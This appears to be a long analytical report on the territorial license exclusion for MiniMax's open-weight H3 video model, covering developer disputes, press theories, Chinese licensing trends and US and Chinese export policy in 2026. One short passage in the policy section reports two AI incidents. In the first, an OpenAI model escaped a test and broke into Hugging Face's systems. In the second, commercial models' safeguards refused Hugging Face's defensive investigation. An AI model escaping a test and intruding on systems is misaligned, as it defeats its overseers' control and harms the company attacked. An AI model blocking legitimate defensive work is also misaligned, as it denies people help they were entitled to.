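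The developers were blunter about the exclusion, writing that it "makes no sense" to restrict weights by country beyond uses that would break that country's laws. They argued that doing so contradicts the basic meaning of openness, which is that everybody is free to download, study and run the model. They hoped such restrictions would not become a trend.

The terms of the license give this argument some support. The Batch reports that the license already prohibits uses that violate local law, so a German who used H3 to make an illegal deepfake would be breaking the license even if Germany were in the permitted territory. The exclusion adds only a ban on Germans' lawful uses.

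According to The Batch, the license requires users in the excluded territories to apply "to ensure [their] usage is lawful, responsible, and without infringing any rights". The ban on unlawful uses already covers that concern about users' behavior. MiniMax could reasonably reply that the real problem is its own legal position, though the license does not give that reason. A rule that tells users to obey the law does not protect the company if a court holds it responsible for releasing the model.

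People in this argument also meant different things by "open". H3 would fail the Open Source Initiative's definition even without the exclusion, because of the license's other restrictions. Many popular models with downloadable weights also fail it. Slyrox and The Batch used a more practical standard, whether developers can download the model and legally use it. By that standard, the exclusion makes H3 open to some developers and not others, depending on where they live.

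The Decoder loosely called H3 an "open model" when it reported that it topped a video ranking. MiniMax's own headline, "MiniMax H3 Is Now Open Source", is harder to defend, because the company used the more careful term "open-weight" throughout its Q&A and had been through a bitter argument about the difference less than four months earlier.

### The M2.7 dispute in April

That argument was over the license for M2.7, which MiniMax at first described as a modified version of the MIT license. The MIT license lets anyone use software commercially with almost no conditions. M2.7's terms used the MIT wording but allowed only non-commercial use. Anyone who wanted to use the model commercially needed written authorization from MiniMax and had to display the words "Built with MiniMax M2.7".

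The reaction was much angrier than the one to H3. In a Hugging Face thread titled *"Open source" my ass*, a user accused MiniMax of lying and called the model "source available with a leash". In the NVIDIA forum thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, a developer called the open-source label "wildly dishonest" and suggested that the community build on M2.5, an earlier version with an open license.

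The same developer complained that MiniMax had replaced a proper license with the restrictive one just before release. On Hugging Face, another user linked to a version from six hours earlier and called it "so much more reasonable". A third user examined the earlier file and concluded that MiniMax had never put it into effect. It may have been a discarded draft, which weakens the evidence for a last-minute switch. The third user also found that one of the file's prohibitions conflicted with the GPL, a common free software license, and joked that MiniMax must be getting its own model to write its licenses.

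The practical dispute was about what counted as commercial use. One user asked whether they needed permission to write a commercial application with a copy of M2.7 on their own machine. Another argued that a hobbyist might use M2.7 to fix a bug in a Linux graphics driver and submit the correction, and companies around the world would then run the resulting code commercially. The commenter thought this would breach the license, an understandable worry given the literal wording. H3's restriction on outputs raises a similar difficulty, since a user cannot easily control where a published clip or a piece of code ends up.

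Lee replied that people inside MiniMax had disagreed about whether to release M2.7 openly, and that the license was "the best outcome I could get". He admitted that calling it a modified MIT license had been a poor choice and said he had already changed the description. He explained on X that the commercial limits were a response to hosting companies that had served degraded versions of MiniMax's models under its name. A user called JoeSmith245 suggested that the company could address this by enforcing its trademark, without restricting everyone else.

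Lee also warned that a backlash would make it harder for him to argue for the next release, because colleagues who opposed open models would point to the thread. Several users thanked him for his efforts, but others found the plea irrelevant. "If you are closed, say it", one wrote. Lee had assured users that personal use was free with "no strings attached", but a critic replied that the license imposed conditions on it too. The critic wanted clear license text instead of "promises from one person in the company" who might lack the authority to interpret it.

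The complaints had some effect. According to an article on BestHub, Lee clarified that using a self-hosted M2.7 to write code was "absolutely allowed and free", and MiniMax then updated the license. Users liked the terms of its next model, M3, better. On MiniMax's page for the model, several people thanked the company for listening, and one called the license "vastly improved" and "community-friendly". Another user still found the definition of commercial use ambiguous and asked MiniMax to fix the text itself.

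H3's license continued this improvement for small businesses in the permitted territory by letting them use the model commercially without asking. Developers in the excluded territories again faced a model that MiniMax called open source but licensed under conditions that did not fit the term, and applicants again had to decide whether to trust Lee's informal assurance over a stricter written text. Slyrox's request for an authorization correctly issued to an individual reflects the same preference for written permission, though Slyrox did not mention M2.7.

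MiniMax seems to have learned from another old complaint. After the release of M2, an earlier language model, the user CyborgPaloma praised the company in *YES!!* for choosing the MIT license, then discovered that MiniMax had switched to a modified version "without saying anything". In the H3 Q&A, the company promises to communicate future license changes clearly "instead of making silent updates".

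## How the press and China analysts interpreted the exclusion

While developers mostly argued about whether H3 deserved to be called open, journalists and China analysts were more interested in why MiniMax had excluded users in the US, EU, UK and South Korea. They suggested that the company might have been protecting itself from lawsuits, responding to pressure from the US government, joining a wider Chinese retreat from openness, or trying to turn people who would have downloaded H3 for free into paying customers.

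The August coverage mostly gave the first explanation. The other three rest largely on writing about Chinese AI in general, some of which predates H3.

### The August coverage

Launch stories on 31 July could not mention the exclusion because MiniMax did not publish the license, which excluded about 900 million people, until two days later. Baptista wrote for Reuters that releasing the weights would extend to video an approach that Chinese AI developers were increasingly adopting. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone) went further, writing in *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源* ("A model 70% cheaper than Seedance announces it is going open source") that, for the first time, everyone had a flagship video model to match ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

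Some Chinese coverage did not mention the exclusion even after the license appeared. On the morning of 3 August, the financial news service Yicai reported the release in a one-paragraph item titled *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* ("General video model MiniMax H3 officially open-sourced"). It gave the maximum resolution and clip length but not the territorial restriction. It also said H3 could produce 2K video, although MiniMax had not released the module that does this.

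About half an hour later, 钛媒体 (TMTPost) published a commentary, *天下苦闭源模型久矣，MiniMax要做多模态领域的Deepseek*, whose title presents MiniMax as the DeepSeek of models that handle text, images, video and sound, after the Chinese company that became famous by giving its language models away. The commentary reported that MiniMax's Hong Kong shares had risen more than 10% that day, to HK$249.40, and treated the rise as investors' approval of H3. Investors were probably not judging the exclusion, since few would have read the license by then. The comparison with DeepSeek is also weak, because DeepSeek's usual licenses give Americans and Europeans the same terms as everyone else.

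Kuai Keji put the exclusion in its headline that evening and added that MiniMax had no choice and that Americans had themselves to blame. It explained that people anywhere can normally use Chinese open models, and that any limits usually concern commercial use. It considered H3's unusual terms less of a conspiracy than many people thought, saying that American companies had sued MiniMax and that MiniMax wanted to avoid legal trouble. Americans who still wanted the model, it said, could take responsibility themselves.

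CBINews reached the same conclusion the next morning. It rejected outside speculation about geopolitical intent and said the exclusion was a defensive measure to avoid weakening MiniMax's position in the American proceedings. That last point goes a little further than Ryan Lee's statement that the restriction stemmed from the litigation.

These two articles are not independent evidence. Both rely on Lee's reply on X, give the same facts in nearly the same order and end with the same argument, so CBINews may have rewritten the earlier piece. Both also list all four excluded territories but explain only the exclusion of the US. A lawsuit in California does not show why users in Germany or South Korea need a separate license. The headlines make this gap harder to notice, since Kuai Keji's mentions only Americans and CBINews's mentions Europe and America but not South Korea.

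The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, gave a broader account, which 박 relayed to Korean readers on 5 August. It attributed the exclusion to regulation and copyright, and quoted a MiniMax representative whose concerns matched those in the company's Q&A. It also described H3 as part of a trend in which Chinese AI companies were tightening their licensing in major markets, while still pursuing open source, as copyright suits over training data and AI-generated work multiplied. This is the only one of the August news reports that can explain the whole list of excluded places, though it does so in general terms and relies on MiniMax's own statements.

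Western coverage was uneven. The Decoder warned readers of "one catch" in the license, the US$20 million revenue limit. A small American studio that read this would have concluded that it could use H3 freely, but the standard license gave it no rights. The Decoder is German, so the exclusion also covered many of its own readers. The Batch reported the restriction on 14 August, and DeepLearning.AI mentioned "unusual restrictions" in the headline of *Minimax's State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open*.

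Yicai also left out the exclusion, so the omission was not limited to Western outlets. It more likely happened because reporters were working quickly from MiniMax's launch material and the model description, which had more detail on what H3 could do than on who could use it.

Sellers of hosted access had a reason to publicize the exclusion, and they sometimes exaggerated its reach. In a Chinese-language version of its guide, Atlas Cloud told readers that they did not need a supercomputer to run H3 but might need a lawyer. It said that the writer's country was excluded and that the reader's probably was too. But the guide uses traditional characters, which are read mainly in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, and the license excludes none of those places.

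### A precaution against lawsuits

MiniMax itself gave this explanation, and Kuai Keji, CBINews and the *South China Morning Post* accepted some version of it. Ten weeks before it released the weights, MiniMax had tried and failed to have the lawsuit dismissed.

The possible damages were also large for a company of MiniMax's size. MiniMax had revenue of US$79.04 million in 2025, according to wjxl-blog, a personal blog that quotes the company's annual report. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, damages for about 530 works would equal that revenue. A court can award much less, and MiniMax had just raised $2 billion, so the suit did not necessarily threaten its survival. But the suit was enough to make the company's lawyers cautious about anything that might look like willful infringement.

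ByteDance also left out the United States when it released its Seedance 2.0 model abroad, and Developments Today, a news site summarizing another outlet's report, considered copyright disputes the likely reason. The site said that Seedance 2.0 had appeared in China in February 2026, and that users soon filled social media with videos of Hollywood stars and copyrighted material. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance and Netflix became involved in legal disputes with ByteDance, which delayed the model's international release. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported that ByteDance added safeguards to Seedance on 19 August after a dispute with the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body.

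MiniMax and ByteDance, two Chinese companies with similar video models and similar opponents, both left the United States out of a release. ByteDance's decision makes the precautionary explanation more believable, because it had no downloadable version of Seedance to protect and no open-source reputation to manage.

ByteDance kept Americans off its hosted service, the kind of product Hollywood had complained about, whereas MiniMax kept selling hosted access to H3 in the United States and withheld only the weights. If MiniMax had only wanted to avoid American liability, it would have had good reason to block hosted access as ByteDance did. MiniMax argues that it can filter hosted requests, but that only partly explains the difference.

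The other difficulty is that MiniMax has pointed to no lawsuit in Europe, the United Kingdom or South Korea, so the explanation there has to rest on regulation, as the *South China Morning Post* recognized. Consistent with that account, MiniMax released an image model, H3-Image, in November under a license that excludes the same four markets, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026). MiniMax had meanwhile put M3, its language model, on the EU market. The company therefore seems to apply the exclusion to models that can depict a real person or a studio's character, which are the models that rules on likeness and copyright affect most. It may also have reused the H3 license because it was ready.

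### A political answer to US pressure

Kuai Keji and CBINews both argued that the exclusion was not politically motivated, but neither named anyone who thought it was. Some readers evidently suspected a political motive, though no identified analyst defends that interpretation.

The suspicion that the exclusion was retaliation is easy to understand, because US-China relations over AI were bad that summer. In June, Alex Lo, a columnist at the *South China Morning Post*, attacked an American decision to cut non-Americans off from the newest models of Anthropic, a leading US developer. On 22 July, eleven days before the H3 license took effect, three senior White House policymakers accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Colville reports in *Moonshot, Revisited* that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist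 of invaluable American intellectual property".

China was also courting other countries. On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese president Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries and AI application centers with the African Union, the Arab League and CELAC, a bloc of Latin American and Caribbean states. The H3 license covers all of those regions but excludes the United States and several of its closest partners.

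The list makes little sense as retaliation, though. The license covers Taiwan and the American allies Japan, Canada and Australia, and retaliation for American policy would not explain why MiniMax excluded South Korea but not Japan. Tencent had already excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea in December 2024, long before the quarrels of 2026, and its license covered the United States. MiniMax also invited Americans to apply for a license and continued to sell them access to H3, which would be odd in a boycott.

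Retaliation would also have hurt Chinese interests. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that the American cutoff only drew the world's attention to China's open-source alternatives. That attention helps China only if Chinese models are available when American ones are not. By excluding Europeans and South Koreans, MiniMax withheld H3 from some of the people who had most recently learned that they could lose access to American models.

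Nothing connects the Chinese government to the clause. The available evidence suggests that the government was willing to let MiniMax license models overseas, although this evidence is from after the clause appeared and does not concern H3 in particular. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) says that in October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval.

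A milder version of the political explanation is harder to rule out. Hostility in Washington may have made MiniMax more afraid of how an American court would treat a Chinese defendant. But MiniMax has not said so, and its legal position was bad enough to worry it regardless of politics.

### A retreat from Chinese openness

Before MiniMax launched H3, analysts had begun to debate whether Chinese companies would stop sharing their best models. The debate concerned Xi's speech in Shanghai, in which he endorsed what his officials call "open source and openness" (开源开放).

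In *China wants the world to use its AI*, a column for Singapore's *Straits Times*, Tan (2026) saw a contradiction. Xi was offering to promote Chinese open-source models worldwide while Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced ones.

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), examined Xi's wording in the first issue of ASPI's *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter that tracks Chinese AI through primary sources. The issue came out in late July, before the launch of H3. Newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal* had taken Xi to be endorsing open-source models. Colville objected that Xi had used a political slogan with a wider meaning:

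- The slogan dates from 2017, when it appeared in China's first official policy document on AI, and seems to cover the sharing of any research or technology that could help China develop AI.
- State media still use it broadly. In March 2026 the news agency Xinhua applied it to sharing the architecture of AI chips.
- Xi therefore promised something closer to the general idea of open source than a guarantee that China's best models would stay open. The term is vague enough for Beijing to withdraw them "should the need arise".

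Colville thought that opening up and closing off both served China's national interest, and that the country might end up with some open models and some closed ones. On 19 July, two days after the speech, Alibaba had announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open, although its predecessor, Qwen 3.7, was closed.

On 1 October, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, took a firmer position in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, judging that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable (Fedasiuk, 2026).

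H3 might look like early support for this prediction, since it was a leading Chinese model with unusual restrictions. The *South China Morning Post* came closest to making the connection in August, when it wrote that Chinese companies were tightening their licenses in major markets. But it treated this as separate from their open-source strategy and attributed it to copyright suits.

The analysts were mostly worried about a different danger, that of Chinese models becoming good at hacking. According to Colville, speculation about the end of Chinese openness grew because a Chinese company might be only four months from building a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic restricted because it is so good at finding security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute had found in July that on hacking tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, matched closed models released four months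 earlier. The Chinese government might not want foreigners to have a model that could break into computer networks, and the company that built it might want to keep it from criminals.

Colville visited Moonshot in April and asked an engineer whether the company would release the weights of a model with Mythos's abilities. The engineer said "Yes, probably", then frowned and admitted to being unsure.

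H3 makes short videos and does not find security flaws, so none of this applies to it. A government worried about losing control of a dangerous technology would also restrict all foreigners, but the H3 license lets people in most countries download the model, modify it and pass it on.

H3 was also a move toward openness by the standards of video models. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, a closed model, on the same day, according to The Decoder. MiniMax had made a top video model available to developers in India, who had none before. H3 looks like a retreat only when compared with the most permissive Chinese language models.

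### Chinese model licenses in 2026

The argument that Chinese labs are retreating from open licensing is stronger when the motive is commercial rather than national security. Old Zhang's AI Learning made the commercial case in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, after MiniMax released M2.7 in April. For two years, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had released models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licenses, which let businesses use them without restriction. The article described a shift away from this practice in 2026, citing M2.7, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-Plus.

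These and later releases restricted users in quite different ways:

| Model | Company | Terms or timing | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Must display the model's name prominently above 100 million monthly users or US$20 million in monthly revenue | Very large businesses, anywhere |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | Alibaba | No weights; API only | Everyone who wants to run it themselves |
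| M2.7 | MiniMax | Written permission for commercial use | Businesses of any size, anywhere |
| Hy3, improved version | Tencent | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| H3 | MiniMax | Authorization above US$20 million in annual revenue; four territories excluded | Larger businesses anywhere; everyone in the excluded territories |
| Qwen 3.8, two versions | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Weights two weeks after launch | Everyone, briefly |

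Moonshot's condition is mild. A company that passes either threshold can keep using Kimi K2.5 without permission or payment if it displays the model's name. Moonshot had attached the same condition to Kimi K2 in July 2025, so the restriction was not new in 2026. MiniMax's threshold for H3 is US$20 million in annual revenue, while Moonshot's revenue threshold is US$20 million a month. A business therefore reaches MiniMax's limit at a twelfth of the size, and it then needs permission.

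Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6-Plus and Qwen 3.7 closed, then released two versions of Qwen 3.8 under Apache 2.0 in mid-August, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 15, 2026* (2026). One was a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in Alibaba's top "Max" class. American companies could download that model and build a business on it less than two weeks after MiniMax had excluded US users from H3.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. The Innermost Loop explains that the model's hacking skills had improved very quickly, and that it nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, though it was much worse at exploiting them. This delay is the only change in the table that fits the security concerns behind the retreat explanation.

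Tencent released the improved Hy3 under Apache 2.0, which contains no territorial limits. People in Europe, the United Kingdom and South Korea could therefore use it, although Tencent's Hunyuan license still excluded them. MINT's *Model Capabilities and Open-Model Markets* (2026) reported on 4 August that the researchers Brand and Lambert had listed the model in a roundup of open models for the newsletter Interconnects. A Chinese company could evidently keep a territorial exclusion for some models and drop it for others, so a clause like H3's does not show that a company is turning away from openness as a whole.

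Moonshot also continued to release weights. In October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026). According to Moonshot's own tests, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the company was not limiting open weights to weaker models.

The Chinese companies therefore moved in different directions in 2026, but several, including MiniMax with H3, offered a model through their API first and released the weights later. The delay lets a company sell access for days or weeks before anyone else can host the model.

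### A way to sell licenses and API access

The last explanation is that MiniMax used the exclusion to make money. The free download would make H3 famous, and users in wealthy markets would then have to pay for hosted access or ask MiniMax for a license.

MiniMax depends on customers abroad. According to wjxl-blog, more than 70% of its 2025 revenue, or over US$55 million, came from outside mainland China. The company had 214,000 business customers and developers in more than 100 countries. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, had risen from minus 24.7% in 2023 to 25.4%. MiniMax had only recently begun to cover those costs, so it had good reason to protect its foreign sales. The figures cover all its products and do not show how much revenue came from the four excluded territories.

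In *Inside MiniMax's Global AI Platform Experiment*, an essay written before H3, Liao saw MiniMax as a sign of where the Chinese industry was heading. Liao argued that companies no longer competed only on model quality, but increasingly on whether they could turn it into users worldwide and lasting revenue. MiniMax had some success with this after releasing H3. In September it announced partnerships in Saudi Arabia, Silicon Valley and Singapore within about two weeks, according to 雷峰网's *国产大模型企业半月「连签三单」，中国 AI 出海正在加速* ("Chinese model company signs three deals in half a month").

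Chinese developers have openly acknowledged a tension between giving models away and selling them. Moonshot's engineers told Colville that without free releases "no-one knows who we are", but said their marketing team preferred closed models for the revenue. Colville cautioned that the meeting lasted only an hour and that Moonshot was trying to charm its Western visitors. The remark about the marketing team is still believable because it did nothing to improve the company's image.

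By November the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi saw H3 as a possible answer to this problem. Its article *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* ("Nvidia team joins in: Chinese video model goes open source and Silicon Valley comes to discuss licenses") reported that the American video company Pika and a team linked to the chipmaker Nvidia had both built on H3. The work by Nvidia and others involved licenses from MiniMax, and Zhidongxi concluded that weights could keep their commercial value after a company published them.

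However, MiniMax did not need the territorial exclusion to get Nvidia to negotiate. Nvidia earns far more than US$20 million a year, so it would have needed authorization to use H3 commercially even if the license had covered the United States. Its involvement shows that a revenue clause can produce licensing deals, but does not explain why MiniMax also excluded whole countries.

A revenue clause applies everywhere but only to businesses that can afford to pay, while a territorial clause applies to everyone in a place, including students, researchers and hobbyists who would never have bought anything. A video studio in Osaka with US$2 million in revenue can use H3 for client work for free, but a studio of the same size in Los Angeles has to apply for a license, buy one from a reseller such as Comfy, or pay for the API. The exclusion could therefore bring MiniMax some small businesses as customers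 that the revenue clause would miss.

Sellers of hosted access immediately understood that anyone excluded by the license was a potential customer for them, as well as for MiniMax. Atlas Cloud reminded readers that the license's list of countries did not apply to API users.

If MiniMax wanted to charge customers who can pay, it chose its list of excluded places poorly. It let small businesses use H3 for free in Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Singapore and the Gulf states, all of which are rich. It could have earned more, and offended Americans and Europeans less, by lowering the revenue threshold worldwide. It had already imposed a worldwide restriction in April, when it required permission for any commercial use of M2.7. Lee's remark that applicants would get access automatically also fits poorly with a sales strategy, at least for individuals.

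Everhem's *Why MiniMax Locking Down Video AI is the Smartest Power Play* gives the bluntest version of the commercial explanation. It mocks concern about copyright, denies that MiniMax was reacting to "legal letters", and calls the restriction "a calculated stress test". The article, published on an obscure site, describes a company limiting foreign access to unreleased weights or to its video-generation service, but MiniMax had released H3's weights and kept the service open to foreigners. No identified analyst argues that MiniMax chose the four territories to sell licenses.

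MiniMax's dependence on foreign customers explains why it kept its API open in the United States much better than it explains the license exclusion. The company earns most of its money abroad, so it has a strong reason to keep selling API access to Americans despite a lawsuit there. ByteDance could afford to leave Americans out of its video service because it has a vast business in China, but MiniMax would have given up part of its main source of income.

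## How policymakers responded

No official, legislator or regulator in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea or China appears to have commented publicly on the H3 exclusion. When MiniMax published the license, American officials were discussing whether to keep Chinese models out of the country, and Chinese officials were discussing whether to allow foreign access to the best ones. Both debates were mainly about language models, especially those that can find security flaws or write malicious code.

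### The accusations against Moonshot

The American debate intensified in July over Moonshot's language model Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. Some American officials believed Moonshot had achieved this by distillation, or training its model on the outputs of a competitor's model.

Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of this in February. According to Colville, Anthropic said that Moonshot had extracted 3.4 million outputs from its models, and that metadata led back to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The White House policymakers who accused Moonshot on 22 July named a specific model they said it had copied, Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched only in June.

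Colville collected several objections. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and concluded that its training data came partly from an older Anthropic model, but not from Fable 5. If Greenblatt is right, Anthropic's general complaint has some support and the White House's version is wrong. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, argued that Moonshot must have done much of the work itself even if it used distillation. The commentator Kevin Xu pointed out that American law does not treat distillation as theft of intellectual property.

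Xu's point mattered because the US government needed a legal basis for acting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that it might sanction or add to a trade blacklist Chinese companies that distill American models on a large scale. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, took this to mean that officials wanted to act against Chinese models but had not yet found the grounds, as she said on the Trivium China Podcast in July. The H3 license forbids much the same practice, but MiniMax can enforce that only as a contract term.

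### A possible American ban

The US administration was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, published by the London think tank Chatham House on 24 July 2026, argued that a ban would mostly hurt American startups and do little for safety. It cited an estimate from the venture capital firm A16Z that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It urged the UK not to copy any American restrictions, because British firms that cannot afford the leading American labs would suffer most.

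The US government would have trouble enforcing a ban on files that people had already downloaded. Schaefer described a proposal to get around this by creating enough legal uncertainty that large companies would avoid Chinese models without a formal ban. She doubted it would work. The United States had banned the Russian company Kaspersky's security software in 2024 without much difficulty, but few Americans wanted new Russian products. Many American companies did want cheap models they could run themselves, and Chinese developers were almost the only suppliers of competitive ones.

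The proposal would have worked much like MiniMax's exclusion, by giving a company's lawyers a reason to advise against using a model that anyone can still download.

### Beijing's talks with AI companies

On 21 July the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese regulators were consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) summarized the report the next day. It named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu as participants and the commerce ministry as the lead regulator. The talks covered the transfer of training data and model weights abroad.

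Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dated the talks to June and stressed that officials had not made any decisions. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. None of these accounts names MiniMax as a participant, though the list of companies may have been incomplete.

Schaefer thought Beijing was trying to balance three concerns:

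- **Competitiveness.** Open weights had won Chinese companies customers around the world, and a permanent export ban would throw that advantage away.
- **Security.** A company can withdraw a closed model if it proves dangerous, but it cannot withdraw weights that people have downloaded.
- **Control over technology.** Officials had begun to worry about foreign companies acquiring advanced Chinese work, particularly after Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup that makes AI agents.

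She guessed that Beijing would compromise by letting companies offer a new model online immediately but making them wait for approval before releasing the weights. H3 followed this order, but nothing suggests that regulators asked for the delay.

Schaefer also expected problems if the commerce ministry ran the system. The ministry had been slow to approve rare earth exports even when everyone involved wanted the sale to go ahead. It had no settled definition of a safe model, and she feared that officials would rather approve nothing than take the blame for a dangerous release.

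### The risk of depending on Chinese weights

The reported talks raised the question of whether foreign businesses that had built products on Chinese models could keep relying on them. Gradient Flow did not expect those models to disappear, but it advised developers to keep a backup provider and to stop assuming that Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek would release downloadable weights worldwide for every future model. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) said in August that restrictions would also harm China by making its models less attractive abroad.

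The usual reply is that nobody can recall a copy someone has already downloaded. Schaefer raised this as a security problem, but it also protects users. If a company in Munich has a model on its own servers, neither the developer nor the Chinese government can switch it off.

Customers of hosted American models had less protection, as the June cutoff of Anthropic's foreign users showed. *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access*, published by The Executive Brief, a little-known site, attributes the cutoff to a US Commerce Department order. It quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, as saying that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality.

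Hugging Face had a different problem with hosted models in July, after an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Schaefer said that when the company tried to investigate with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish between an attacker and a company defending itself. Hugging Face used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

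A downloaded copy gets older, and its owner may never receive a better version. Schaefer thought this might soon matter less for routine work such as processing documents, because businesses could keep using an adequate model for years. A video studio has more reason to worry, since its clients can compare its work with clips from the newest models.

The reply also doesn't account for licenses like H3's. A studio in Munich could keep its copy of H3 indefinitely without ever having had permission to use it. The July arguments about dependence assumed that a developer who published weights wanted foreigners to use them.

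### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and science ministry published a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment. According to Schaefer, China had previously used the same catalogue to stop an unapproved transfer of TikTok's technology.

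In the magazine 南风窗 (*Nanfengchuang*), 荣智慧 (2026) set out the thresholds for large models. The draft would restrict the core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The draft would also restrict models of any size trained on what China classes as "important data", and would prohibit exports of models trained on the more sensitive "core data".

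AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that one of the ministry's aims was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网), reported that the draft export controls would not cover models that companies had already open-sourced, and that future open releases could receive automatic licenses. The ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that exporters using automatic licenses could essentially go ahead once they had filed the paperwork.

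In 荣智慧's examples, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions would be exempt from the restrictions because anyone can already download them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the global top ten, would be exempt for the same reason. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the size limit but would not be exempt because it is closed.

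The controls would not cover access through an API, website or app, even if the underlying model were restricted. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic license.

Beijing and MiniMax both left hosted access alone but took opposite approaches to releasing weights. Beijing's draft makes it easier to publish a model for everyone than to install a closed one for a foreign customer. MiniMax, by contrast, will consider individual customers in the excluded territories but does not give the public there the same rights as people elsewhere.

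The leniency could be temporary. Even an automatic license gives officials a record of each release, and they could later make the review stricter. If they did, Schaefer's warning about slow approvals would apply to open models too. For now, the ministry says it wants to encourage open source. Its spokesperson said in a published interview that officials consulted major companies before drafting the rules.

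### Whether the controls explain or cover H3

No report on the draft controls connects them to H3. The ministries published them about eleven weeks after the H3 license took effect, and the ministry said they were not aimed at any particular country. Their only geographic preference is for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Members would receive extra help with technology exports for joint projects. According to Chatham House, all 29 founding members are in the Global South. The H3 license, by contrast, applies the same terms to users in Japan and Canada as to users in Brazil.

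From 16 October, companies had to register before exporting any technology on the proposed list, including by licensing it for use abroad. Six days later, the CCTV-affiliated account said in its post on MiniMax's registration that MiniMax and DeepSeek had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

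"Rights" is too strong a word for what the temporary rule supports. The ministry's announcement requires exporters to supply details such as the recipient, destination and expected value, but does not describe an approval step. *China won't stop its AI from going global* also notes that foreigners were using DeepSeek's models long before the registration.

MiniMax kept its exclusion after registration and applied it to H3-Image in November, EconoTimes reported. If Chinese export policy had been the obstacle, MiniMax would have had less reason to keep the exclusion once it had registered.

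The draft controls might not cover H3, since its 33 billion parameters are about a sixtieth of the limit. MiniMax has not published enough about H3's training to show how much computation it took. H3 could meet the top-ten test if officials applied the test to video models separately, because it ranked in the top three in several categories in August.

Even then, the H3-Base files MiniMax published in August would probably qualify as technology in the public domain, unless officials decided that a license with territorial limits did not count as open source. The parts MiniMax kept back, including the undistilled weights it offers its highest-paying customers, would not have that protection. If they met a threshold, MiniMax would have to deal with the ministry before licensing them to a foreign studio.

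### How a company's exclusion differs from a government ban

MiniMax's exclusion and a government ban could both leave an American studio unable to use a Chinese model lawfully, but they work differently:

| | H3's territorial exclusion | A US ban, as discussed in July | China's draft export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | MiniMax | The US government | Chinese ministries |
| Who must comply | People who use the weights | People and companies in the United States | Exporters of Chinese technology |
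| Hosted API | Stays open | Could close, depending on the terms | Stays open |
| Enforcement | MiniMax has to bring a claim | The government can impose penalties | The government can refuse a license |
| Exceptions | MiniMax can grant a separate license | Only the government can grant them | The commerce ministry can license restricted technology |

MiniMax could also quickly add the United States to the permitted territory by publishing a new license, and it can decide not to pursue people who ignore the current one. Companies can't waive a government ban, even if buyer and seller both want the deal.

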